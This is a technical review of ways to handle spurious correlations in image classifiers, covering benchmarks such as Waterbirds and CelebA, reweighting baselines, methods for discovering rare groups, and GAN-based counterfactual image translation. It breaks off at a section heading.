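# Synthesizing rare-subgroup and counterfactual images to train robust classifiers

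## Background: rare groups, worst-group accuracy and image generators

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a label to a picture, such as a bird's species or a skin lesion's diagnosis. It learns from labeled examples and can come to rely on anything in them that helps predict the label, including things that are not part of what the label describes. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) list several cases in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Most photographs labeled "tench" in the ImageNet collection show an angler holding the fish. Networks trained to recognize pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital.

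A property of this kind is called a spurious attribute because it is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The classifier fails on images that break this correlation, and the training set ushas few of them. One remedy is to add images made by a generative model, either from a text description or by editing real photographs. Other methods make better use of the existing images, and generation has to be compared with those methods.

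### The benchmarks and their groups

The most common test case is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Its images show birds cut out of one photo collection and pasted onto landscapes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, are labeled "waterbird", and all other birds are labeled "landbird". The background is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background and 5% on the other.

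A group is the set of all images that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. Here that attribute is the background, which gives four groups. A minority group is a small group that breaks the usual link between label and attribute. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) counts the images in each group, and the last column adds the score a classifier would get if it used only the background.

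| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy from background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

The counts fit the 95% rule, since 184 is 5% of the 3,682 landbirds and 56 is 5% of the 1,113 waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues print the same four numbers but assign them to the wrong groups, listing 3,498 waterbirds on water. Some of the bird labels are also wrong, and LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) note in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that researchers usually leave them uncorrected.

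The background-only classifier gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%, and misses every image in the two minority groups. Test averages can hide this too. The test set divides each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds, so a plain average would come to 50%. But Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, a convention that later papers follow, and this brings the figure back to 95%. Hence the measure that matters most here, worst-group accuracy, which is the test accuracy on whichever group the classifier does worst on:

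$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \text{(test accuracy on group } g)$$

Real networks also tend to rely on the background, though not as completely as the background-only rule. A network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the standard way reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

Two other benchmarks, CelebA and MetaShift, recur. CelebA consists of celebrity photographs labeled by hair color, blond or not, and the spurious attribute is gender. Its 162,770 training images include 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men and 22,880 blond women, but only 1,387 blond men. In the version of MetaShift that Luo and colleagues use, the label is cat or dog. The 1,024 training images show cats on beds (348) or sofas (202) and dogs with bikes (350) or benches (124). Every test image shows a cat or dog with a shelf, so neither test group has any training images.

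Scores on small test groups are noisy. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, and the worst-group accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues report for it have standard deviations of two to four points, so a one-point lead on CelebA is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

There are two ways to add images to a minority group. One is to generate new members, such as any waterbird in any forest. The other is to start from a particular photograph and make a counterfactual image, in which one property changes and the rest is meant to stay the same. For example, a gull over the sea becomes the same gull among trees. *Model Patching* (Goel, Gu et al., 2020) formalizes this idea with coupled sets. Each image belongs to a set with one member for every group in its class, and the members share everything relevant to the class and differ only in what marks the group. A classifier that ignores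 the spurious attribute should make the same prediction for the whole set. Most members of these sets are not in any dataset. For Waterbirds, one could make them by cutting out the bird and pasting it onto a different background, but for CelebA it is much less clear what the male counterpart of a given woman looks like, or which of her features should stay the same.

### Why ordinary training learns the background

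Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the network weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over all $n$ training images:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of this average, so a network too small to fit every image can get them wrong and raise the average only slightly.

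That explanation is incomplete, because large networks do fit all their training images. The network with 60.0% worst-group accuracy on test images had 100% accuracy on the training images of every group. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, propose an explanation based on memorization. A network can reach zero training error on Waterbirds by using the background and memorizing the 240 exceptions. It can also use the bird, but birds vary in pose, size and species and are harder to recognize than a stretch of sea, so it would have to memorize the hard cases among all 4,795 images. If training tends toward solutions that memorize fewer images, the network will rely on the background.

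They proved a version of this for a simplified linear classifier, where training converges on the smallest weights that separate the classes. The squared size of those weights need grow only with the number of minority examples if the classifier uses the spurious feature, but it grows with the total number of examples if the classifier uses the real one. The proof requires that the majority be large and the spurious feature be the clearer signal. In simulations with 3,000 data points, larger models did worse on the worst group when both conditions held, and the harm disappeared once the groups were of equal size. The proof is the best theoretical reason to expect added images to help, since each new image of a waterbird on land is one more exception that a classifier relying on the background has to memorize.

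Studies of trained networks support this. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the high training accuracy on minority images to a small portion of a network's neurons. Perturbing them substantially lowers accuracy on the minority but barely changes it on the majority. In *FairDropout* (2025), switching off the neurons most critical to individual minority images improved worst-group accuracy on test data in about 75% of cases. So those neurons had memorized the training images and helped little with new ones, often lowering accuracy.

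### GroupDRO, JTT and DFR

Methods that generate training images are usually compared with three that don't. These three are strong baselines, raising worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from about 75% under ERM to between 87% and 93%.

GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, replaces the average over all images with the average loss of the worst group:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

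where $g_i$ is the group of image $i$ and $n_g$ the number of training images in group $g$. The method needs a group label for every training image. In practice the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps one weight per group. At each step it raises the weight of a group in proportion to the exponential of that group's loss, rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and then updates the network, with each image counting according to its group's weight. A group with high loss gains influence until its loss comes down. This differs from fixed upweighting by inverse group size, under which each waterbird on land would simply count 62 times as much as a landbird on land.

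GroupDRO is known to lose its advantage when a network can drive the loss on every training image to zero, because the worst group's loss is then also zero, leaving no reason to give that group more weight. With ordinary settings, GroupDRO did no better than ERM on CelebA. It works when a strong penalty on large weights or early stopping keeps the network from fitting the training data perfectly.

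*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) needs no group labels on the training images. It first trains an ordinary model for a limited time and collects the training images that the model gets wrong. It then trains a second model from scratch on a dataset that repeats each of these errors many times. Minority images are far more common among the errors than in the full training set, so the errors serve as a rough substitute for the missing group labels. On Waterbirds, the errors included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, which made up about a fifth of all the errors, and the second model saw each error 100 times per pass through the data. About half of the errors were waterbirds on water, where the background does not mislead. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first model missed these because waterbirds are the rarer class. Repeating them also helped, as worst-group accuracy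 fell by 6 points when they were left out of the error set. Swapping every image in the error set for a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups mattered much more than the particular images.

JTT still depends on group labels in the validation set, the held-out images that researchers use to choose settings such as the number of repetitions. But *Let Samples Speak* (2025) points out that in many real datasets, nobody has labeled the groups or knows how they arose.

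Deep feature reweighting (DFR) rests on the finding that ERM networks can learn the features they need even when they classify rare groups poorly. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no minority images, and its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. On images of birds against plain gray, the same network reached 94%, about as good as a network trained on balanced data. It had learned to recognize the birds, but its last layer, which turns the features computed by the earlier layers into a prediction, gave too much weight to the background. DFR therefore keeps the ERM-trained earlier layers unchanged, discards the last one, and fits a new one by logistic regression on a small set in which all groups have equal size.

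Standard DFR takes its balanced set from the validation set, which for Waterbirds contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training images for this step works clearly less well. Some of DFR's strength therefore comes from extra real photographs of the rare groups, and a generative method that doesn't use them has a harder task.

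### What reweighting cannot supply

None of these methods adds new images. GroupDRO and JTT only give more weight to the 56 existing images of waterbirds on land. A network trained on the same image a hundred times as often can learn to classify it by an incidental detail, such as a branch or patch of light, that doesn't help it recognize other waterbirds. In the GroupDRO experiments, even with a strong weight penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group dropped by 15.4 points from training to test, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group.

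The problem gets worse as the network gets larger. In the 2020 study, Sagawa and colleagues upweighted the minority groups of CelebA and trained networks of increasing width. Error on the worst group rose from 25.6% for the narrowest network to more than 60% for networks that fit all the training data. They explain this with a linear model, in which weighted and unweighted training reach exactly the same solution once the classifier can separate the training examples perfectly. Discarding majority images until all groups were the same size worked, but on Waterbirds that leaves 4 × 56 = 224 training images, under 5% of the data. Generating images for the small groups aims for the same balance while keeping every real image.

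LaBonte and colleagues saw a related failure when they balanced classes rather than groups by repeating images of the smaller class. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA collapsed over a long training run. They believe the model overfit to the blond men, because repetition showed it each of their images far more often. They did not see the collapse on Waterbirds, whose classes are less unequal, and stopping training early at the right point appears to mitigate it. Repetition therefore raises the risk of overfitting but does not make it inevitable, and a carefully tuned method can perform well with 56 images.

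DFR has a different limit, which is that it can only reweight features the network already has. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on composite pictures with an easy handwritten digit on top and a harder image below, where the label depended on the harder image. They could recover the harder feature well in most settings, but not when the lower half showed a car or a truck and the digit matched the label in every training image. In that case, images in which the digit doesn't match the label have to come from outside the training set.

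### How generators make an image

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and estimates the probability that it is a real one from the training set. Training alternates between them: an update to the discriminator makes it better at telling real from generated images, and an update to the generator makes its images score higher with the discriminator. In the original formulation both pull on the same quantity,

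$$\min_{G}\ \max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

with $x$ a real image. The correction for the generator travels back through the discriminator, so it indicates which pixels gave the image away. No step compares a generated image with one particular photograph; the images only have to be hard to tell from real ones as a collection. After training, a fresh draw of random numbers yields a new image in a single pass. The generator can also take a photograph as its input, and it then learns to translate one kind of image into another, which is how Goel and colleagues produce their counterfactuals.

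A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, the openly available model that Luo and colleagues build on, works on a compressed version of the image, which a separate network produces and can later expand again. During training, the program adds a random amount of noise to a compressed image, and the main network learns to predict that noise from three things: the noisy image, the noise level and the caption. The caption enters as a series of vectors, and each region of the image draws on the words relevant to it through a mechanism called cross-attention. To generate, the program starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise, subtracts part of it and repeats, 50 times in this case, before expanding the result to 512 by 512 pixels. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and one without ($\epsilon_\varnothing$),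 and the program exaggerates the difference,

$$\hat{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\varnothing+s\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

with $s = 7.5$ as the usual strength, so that the image follows the text more closely. Stable Diffusion learned from a vast collection of captioned pictures from the web. A prompt for a pelican in a bamboo forest can therefore draw on pelicans and forests that appear nowhere in Waterbirds, though in those web pictures, too, most pelicans are near water.

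## Finding which combinations of label and attribute are missing

A prompt for a pelican in a bamboo forest is useful only to someone who knows that the training set has few waterbirds in forests. This is easy to find out with group labels, but without them researchers have to infer the gaps from captions, from how the images cluster, or from a classifier's behavior.

### Counting labeled groups

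If every training image has a group label, counting the images in each group shows which combinations are rare or missing. On Waterbirds, bringing the smaller group in each class up to the size of the larger one would take 3,314 more images of landbirds on water and 1,001 more of waterbirds on land. On CelebA, it would take 21,493 more images of blond men, while the non-blond class is already nearly balanced between men and women. MetaShift has two labels and four training contexts, and four of the eight combinations are empty: cats with bikes or benches, and dogs on beds or sofas.

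Counting can find missing combinations only among attributes that somebody thought to label, and no count of MetaShift's training data would reveal that its test images contain shelves.

### Naming the cue

Without group labels, one option is to caption the images and test which of the things mentioned affect the classifier. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *ASPIRE*, do this with only the class labels and an ERM-trained classifier:

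1. Sample training images that the classifier gets right. Most of these come from majority groups, so they should contain the cue.
2. Caption each image with an image-captioning model.
3. Have a language model, GPT-4, extract the foreground objects and the background from the caption, leaving out whatever corresponds to the label. It also suggests a contrasting background. For a dog sled in the snow with a man and two dogs, it returns the man and the dogs, the snow, and a desert as the alternative.
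4. Edit the image, either erasing one object and filling the hole or replacing the background.
5. Run the classifier on the edited image, and record the term if the prediction is now wrong.
6. Merge similar phrases and keep the three most frequent terms for each class.

ASPIRE identified lakes, beaches and water as cues for waterbirds, and forests, woods and branches as cues for landbirds. It identified "woman" as a cue for blond faces and found none for non-blond faces, which agrees with the even gender split in that class. The method also works when the training set has no minority images. Ghosh and colleagues count none among the 19,097 training images of Hard ImageNet, a collection of 15 ImageNet classes with strong spurious cues, and ASPIRE still identified dogs and snow as cues for dog sleds.

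A changed prediction shows that the edit mattered to the classifier, but the erased object may have been a legitimate reason for the label. For example, "keyboard" is one of the terms for the label "space bar", and erasing a keyboard also erases its space bar. Erasing the woman from a portrait also removes her hair. The editing tools make mistakes too. Ghosh and colleagues show cases where replacing the background changed the foreground object, and where removing a person also removed the person's spectacles. Keeping only frequent terms filters out isolated errors, but not those that recur across a class. The method also never tests cues that the captions leave out, such as a faint texture or a small mark on an X-ray.

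Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, look for named cues without editing anything. A vision-language model tags each training image with keywords, and they discard the class label itself. For each class $c$ they keep the keywords $a$ that make the class more likely, so that $P(c\mid a)>P(c)$, and choose the one with the highest mutual information,

$$I(Z_c;W_a)=H(Z_c)-H(Z_c\mid W_a)$$

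where $Z_c$ records whether an image belongs to the class, $W_a$ whether it has the keyword, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Both conditions are necessary. On BFFHQ, a set of faces labeled young or old in which most young faces are women and most old ones men, the first condition alone selected the rare keywords "snacks" and "brazil". The second alone selected "man" for both classes. Together they gave "woman" for young and "man" for old.

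On a version of Waterbirds with no minority images, the same procedure found "water" and "forest". The procedure is simpler than ASPIRE, but it returns only one cue per class and does not check whether a classifier uses that cue. It also cannot distinguish spurious keywords from genuine ones. For example, "duck" could pass both conditions even though it describes the bird.

### Clustering the images of each class

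Images may still cluster by a cue that nobody has named. SAGE, the method of Luo and colleagues, uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to turn each training image into a list of numbers $z$. It then clusters each class separately, so it compares waterbirds only with other waterbirds, and the background is one of the main differences left.

The clustering algorithm, affinity propagation, does not require the number of clusters in advance. It uses the similarity of every pair of images, $s(i,k)=-\lVert z_i-z_k\rVert^2$, to choose images that represent others. It repeatedly updates two scores for each pair. One measures how well image $k$ would represent image $i$ compared with the other candidates, and the other measures how much the remaining images support choosing $k$ as a representative. Once the scores settle, the algorithm assigns each image to the representative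 with the highest sum of the two scores. CelebA has too many image pairs for this, so Luo and colleagues cluster 10,000 widely spread images per class and assign every image to the nearest representative.

They then used the true attribute labels to check the clusters. Their measure is purity, the share of images whose attribute is the most common one in their cluster:

$$\text{purity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\max_{a}\ \bigl|\{i\in C_k : a_i=a\}\bigr|$$

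where $C_k$ is cluster $k$ and $N$ the number of images. A high purity can be misleading when one attribute dominates a class, because even a single cluster per class would then score well. The last column gives that score, calculated from the group counts.

| Dataset | Clusters | Purity | Purity with one cluster per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 180 | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 1,089 | 98.2% | 58.0% |
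| MetaShift | 113 | 72.5% | 63.2% |

The clusters separate men from women very well on CelebA. The improvement on Waterbirds is smaller, and the MetaShift result is weak because even random clusters of about ten images would score somewhat above 63.2%.

Overall purity is also a poor measure of how well the clusters separate the smallest group. On CelebA, 1.8% of the images, or about 3,300, are in clusters where the other gender is more common. All 1,569 blond men in the data used for this check could in principle be among them. Luo and colleagues provide some direct evidence that small groups get their own clusters, showing two Waterbirds clusters, of 25 training images each, that correspond to birds on the mismatched background. But the purity check was probably easier than the real task, because it included the validation images, which raise the number of landbirds on water from 184 to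 650.

The choice of network also affects purity. With features from DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, purity on Waterbirds was 86.9%, barely higher than with one cluster per class.

SAGE generates more images for small clusters, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some of these clusters may reflect pose or lighting. They argue that the extra images can still help, since the classifier sees its classes in more varied conditions and no real images are dropped. But some of the generated images then go to groups that were not the problem. Clustering also cannot find a combination that has no training images, such as dogs on beds in MetaShift.

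### Treating low-loss images as the majority

A classifier that relies on the background can help sort the images, because its loss tends to be low where the background matches the label and high where it doesn't. In *DDB*, Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025) treat the $K$ images with the lowest loss in each class as the majority. A diffusion model then replaces the animal or hair and keeps the rest of the image, so a landbird on land becomes a waterbird on land.

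The table compares their selections with the whole class. The CelebA and MetaShift shares use group counts from the supplement to *DDB*, which uses a version of CelebA with equal numbers of blond and non-blond faces. For MetaShift, "minority" here means the rarer context in each class, which is sofas for cats and benches for dogs.

| Class | Majority images selected | Minority images selected | Minority share of selection | Minority share of class |
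|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 1,292 | 8 | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Non-blond faces | 6,875 | 5,125 | 42.7% | 51.2% |
| Blond faces | 1,999 | 1 | 0.05% | 5.7% |
| Cats | 256 | 144 | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| Dogs | 290 | 110 | 27.5% | 28.3% |

Selecting low-loss images picks out the majority very well for landbirds and blond faces. For waterbirds it excludes nothing, because $K$ covers the whole class. It fails for non-blond faces, where men are the supposed majority but 5,125 of the 12,000 selected images show women. Giving these women blond hair produces more blond women, which CelebA already has in large numbers. Yazdan Parast and colleagues explain that the class has no clear majority and say that group labels help in this case. On MetaShift the selection barely differs from the whole class, but this does little harm, since replacing a cat with a dog on either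 a bed or a sofa gives a combination that the training set lacks.

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) gives a condition for when loss can separate the groups. It models the classifier's raw scores within a class as a mixture of two normal distributions,

$$\varepsilon\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_{\min},\sigma_{\min}^2)+(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_{\mathrm{maj}},\sigma_{\mathrm{maj}}^2)$$

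with $\varepsilon$ the minority's share. For a given share and spread, taking images from the two ends can balance the groups only if the two means are far enough apart. If a network classifies non-blond men and women about equally well, the means are close together and the loss reveals little about gender.

### Starting from the classifier's mistakes

Li, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, start with the training images that an ERM classifier gets wrong. Their method, SCGS, clusters the errors within each class because they can have different causes. For example, the classifier may misclassify one cat as a dog because of a tree in the image and another because of a chair. SCGS then samples a number of images equal to 20% of the errors, favoring those near the center of each cluster.

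For each sampled image, Grad-CAM++ uses the network's gradients to map which regions contributed most to the wrong prediction. If the classifier called a waterbird in a forest a landbird, the map should highlight the trees. SCGS keeps the highlighted regions and uses Stable Diffusion to regenerate the rest from the correct label, which should give a new waterbird among the same trees. Unlike ASPIRE, SCGS doesn't need the cue to be named, but it does need some minority images that the classifier gets wrong. A network that fits its training set perfectly makes no errors on it, which is why Liu and colleagues limit the training of JTT's first model.

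Some errors have causes other than a missing background. About half of the images JTT misclassified were waterbirds on water. For such an image, Grad-CAM++ might highlight part of the bird, and SCGS would then preserve the bird and replace the background.

Wrong labels are a more serious problem. If one in ten Waterbirds labels were wrong, about 350 landbirds on land would be labeled "waterbird", six times the number of real waterbirds on land. A classifier that uses the background can't distinguish the two groups, since both show land and have the label "waterbird". SCGS could then keep a landbird and add it to the training set as a waterbird. DDB's selection should be less prone to this error, since mislabeled images rarely have low loss.

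The same problem affects methods that only reweight. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) found that the errors one such method selects for retraining included the true minority images at every noise level, but mislabeled majority images increasingly outnumbered them as noise grew. A loss function designed to tolerate wrong labels did not prevent this. Correcting labels by comparing each image with its nearest neighbors helps when the wrong labels are spread evenly. But Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, found that worst-group accuracy can still drop substantially when the wrong labels are concentrated in the minority groups. They also cite earlier studies suggesting that wrong class labels can badly hurt even methods that use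 group labels.

### Group labels used for tuning

Several methods that find groups without group labels still use them elsewhere. Yazdan Parast and colleagues choose $K$ by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels for that set. They also need 20 to 40 minority images per class to teach the diffusion model what the class looks like, and they take these either from the validation set, using its group labels, or from high-loss training images. Ghosh and colleagues use the size of the minority groups to set the number of images to add on Waterbirds and CelebA, although they suggest that a search could set it instead. Li and colleagues use two clusters per class on Waterbirds and CelebA and four on MetaShift. These counts match the number of attribute values in each training set, which would be hard to guess for a dataset that nobody had studied.

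The validation data used to tune a method and pick the final model can matter more than the method itself. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, JTT reaches 81.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA when tuned with validation group labels and 40.6% without them, which is below the 44.6% of ordinary training. Seo and colleagues note that earlier work picked the final model by its accuracy on mismatched test images, meaning those that break the correlation. They tested Learning from Failure, a relative of JTT, on Waterbirds without minority images. Its accuracy on mismatched test images was 39.9% when they picked the model on validation data resembling the training set, and 71.6% when they picked it on the mismatched test images.

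SAGE comes closest to working without group labels because Luo and colleagues do not use the validation set and report fixing the settings beforehand, though some settings differ between benchmarks.

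## Translating images between subgroups with GANs

Once researchers know which groups are rare, they can try to make more images of them. In 2020, several teams did this with GANs, mostly by training them to translate photographs from one group into another. Newer methods mostly use diffusion models, though some keep the losses that GAN translators introduced.

### Training a translator without matched pairs

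The obvious way to train a translator is with matched pairs, such as the same gull photographed over the sea and in a forest, but such pairs rarely exist. CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, needs only two collections of images, $X$ and $Y$. It trains one generator $G$ from $X$ to $Y$, another generator $F$ from $Y$ to $X$, and a discriminator for each collection. The adversarial loss for $G$ is the usual GAN objective with a photograph $x$ in place of the random numbers:

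$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G,D_Y)=\mathbb{E}_{y}[\log D_Y(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1-D_Y(G(x)))]$$

This loss compares only whole collections, so nobody has to say which $y$ corresponds to which $x$. For the same reason, it is too weak on its own. A generator could turn each photograph into an unrelated member of $Y$, or turn all of them into the same image. CycleGAN therefore adds a cycle-consistency loss, which penalizes any difference between a photograph and the result of translating it there and back:

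$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G,F)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\lVert F(G(x))-x\rVert_1\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\lVert G(F(y))-y\rVert_1\big]$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences between pixels. If $G$ discarded the bird's pose, $F$ could not restore it. The full objective adds $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}$, with $\lambda=10$, to the two adversarial losses. An optional identity loss penalizes $G$ for changing images that already belong to $Y$. Without it, CycleGAN often turned Monet's daytime paintings into photographs of sunsets.

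Zhu and colleagues tested the losses by training CycleGAN to translate street photographs into maps that label each pixel as road, car, building and so on. With both kinds of loss, it labeled 58% of the pixels correctly, compared with 53% with the adversarial losses alone and 10% with the cycle loss alone. The 53% is misleading because that version produced the same map for every photograph. A translator trained on matched pairs of photographs and maps reached 85%.

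CycleGAN often succeeded at changing colors and textures but had little success with shapes. It barely changed the picture when the task was to turn dogs into cats. Replacing water with trees is mostly a change of texture, so CycleGAN should work better on Waterbirds than on CelebA, where men and women also differ in face shape.

### Hidden traces and invented tumors

The cycle loss permits any change that the second generator can undo, even if the information needed to undo it is invisible. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) demonstrated this in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* by training CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map generated from it looked plain gray there, yet the dots reappeared when CycleGAN translated the map back into a photograph.

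The generated map contained a faint, fine-grained pattern that encoded the missing details. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 ruined the reconstruction, as did JPEG compression. Chu and colleagues explain that many different photographs correspond to the same map, so the visible map can't contain everything needed to recover the original. The cycle loss rewards the generators for storing the rest where the discriminator doesn't detect it.

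Translating an image of a waterbird from sea to forest raises the same problem, because translating it back must restore the exact waves. The forest image may still contain traces of the sea, and a classifier might learn to use them. Chu and colleagues did not test this, but their result means that a low cycle loss is poor evidence that the translation preserved the visible content.

The adversarial loss causes a different failure, which can change the label. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) translated brain scans from one type of MRI image (Flair) to another (T1). They trained eleven CycleGANs, varying the share of T1 training images with tumors from 0% to 100%, while half of the Flair training images showed tumors. They then translated 300 new scans and used a separate classifier, which was 80% accurate,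 to detect tumors in the results.

The classifier found more tumors in the translated scans as the share of T1 training images with tumors rose. At 0%, CycleGAN removed tumors from sick patients' scans, and at 100% it added them to healthy ones. The loss causes this because, when all the real T1 scans are healthy, the discriminator can use any tumor to identify a translated image. Models trained on matched pairs were more stable. The most stable model had no discriminator and only minimized pixel error, but it failed on tumors when its training data contained none.

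Cohen and colleagues advise doctors not to interpret translated scans, but say they do not want to discourage their use as extra training data. But if a scan gains or loses a tumor in translation and keeps its old label, it becomes a mislabeled training example. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, suggests that when annotations mark the important feature, an additional loss on that region can require the translator to preserve it.

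Spurious correlations create these conditions. In Waterbirds, waterbirds make up 1.6% of the birds on land and 85% of the birds on water. A single translator trained on all the birds to turn land images into water images could make its output look more typical by turning songbirds into gulls.

### One translator for each pair of groups in a class

The first stage of model patching avoids this by translating only between groups of the same class. Goel and colleagues' implementation, CAMEL (CycleGAN Augmented Model Patching), trains one CycleGAN for each pair of groups within a class, so Waterbirds needs one for landbirds and one for waterbirds. Because both groups in a pair contain the same class, the adversarial loss does not push the translator to change it. The translator can still change other features that differ between the groups along with the background, such as species if the few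 waterbirds on land happen to be mostly ducks.

Splitting the data this way leaves few images for training each translator. The waterbird translator trained on 56 images from each background and the landbird translator on 184 from each. (The paper lists the two numbers the other way round, but there are only 56 waterbirds on land.) For CelebA, Goel and colleagues used 1,000 images per group. Training was unstable, so they chose the best model by inspecting samples from several stages.

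The trained translators convert every training image into the other group of its class. This produces more than a thousand new images of waterbirds on land, showing birds that previously appeared only on water. The land backgrounds are less new, because the translator learned them from the 56 photographs already in the training set.

In the second stage, the classifier trains on real and translated images, using a variant of GroupDRO and a penalty for giving different predictions for versions of the same image. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with standard deviations in parentheses. The Waterbirds and CelebA figures are averages of three runs.

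| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO | CAMEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, uncropped | 72.71% (2.36) | 83.81% (0.39) | 89.12% (0.36) |
| CelebA, undersampled | 62.22% (6.83) | 82.20% (3.13) | 83.90% (1.31) |
| Skin lesions | 65.59% (1.17) | 64.97% (3.15) | 77.45% (0.35) |

Goel and colleagues use nonstandard versions of the first two datasets. They keep the whole Waterbirds image, which makes the task harder, whereas Sagawa and colleagues crop it to the center and so remove some of the background. They also remove all but 4,054 of CelebA's 71,629 images of non-blond women, so that gender is equally misleading in both classes.

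CAMEL's 5.3-point lead over GroupDRO on Waterbirds is far larger than the variation between runs. But GroupDRO does worse on this version of Waterbirds than on the usual one, where methods that generate no images reach 87% to 93%. CAMEL's 89.12% is therefore not evidence that it beats a well-tuned baseline. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so CAMEL's 1.7-point lead there is too small to mean much.

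The translated images also account for only part of the gain. Adding them to ordinary training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 76.88%, about 4 points above ERM, and the second stage added the other 12 points.

The skin-lesion images come from the ISIC collection, where colored bandages appear in about half of the benign cases and in none of the malignant ones. A classifier can therefore learn that a bandage means a benign lesion. Goel and colleagues trained a translator on 100 benign images with bandages and 100 without. They could not generate malignant lesions with bandages, the group that matters most, because a translator for that class would have had no examples to learn from. CAMEL can therefore weaken the cue only by showing the classifier benign lesions with and without a bandage.

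Accuracy on malignant lesions still rose from 65.59% under ERM to 78.86%. However, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks malignant lesions above benign ones, was 92.5% for both. Part of the improvement may come from calling more lesions malignant, which moving ERM's decision threshold could also achieve. The same scores also appear in the appendix as validation results, and Goel and colleagues used validation data to choose their models, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

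### Translated faces compared with reweighting

A slightly earlier experiment isolates the effect of the images better, because it trains the same simple classifier on each version of the data. In *Contrastive Examples for Addressing the Tyranny of the Majority*, Sharmanska, Hendricks and colleagues (2020) predicted whether CelebA faces were smiling, with gender and age as the spurious attributes. They used StarGAN, which has one generator for all the groups. The generator takes a photograph and the desired gender and age, and an additional classifier checks that the output shows that gender and age. Each face gained three counterparts with the same label: one of the other gender, one of the other age group, and one with both changed.

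They also tried two alternatives that use only real images. One reweights the images, and the other pairs each face with similar faces from the other groups. Sharmanska and colleagues report true and false positive rates for each gender and age, which convert directly into accuracy on the eight groups.

| Training data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 89.7% | 79.7% |
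| Real images, reweighted | 89.3% | 85.7% |
| Real images and GAN counterparts | 88.9% | 85.0% |
| Real images and similar real faces | 88.8% | 85.1% |

The GAN raised worst-group accuracy by about 5 points, but so did both of the simpler methods. One reason may be that the classifier was a logistic regression on features from a fixed face-recognition network, so it could reweight those features but not learn new ones from the generated images. StarGAN was also trained without the smile labels, so in principle it could add or remove smiles if they were more common in one group, as CycleGAN did with tumors.

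### Flipping one attribute in a GAN's latent space

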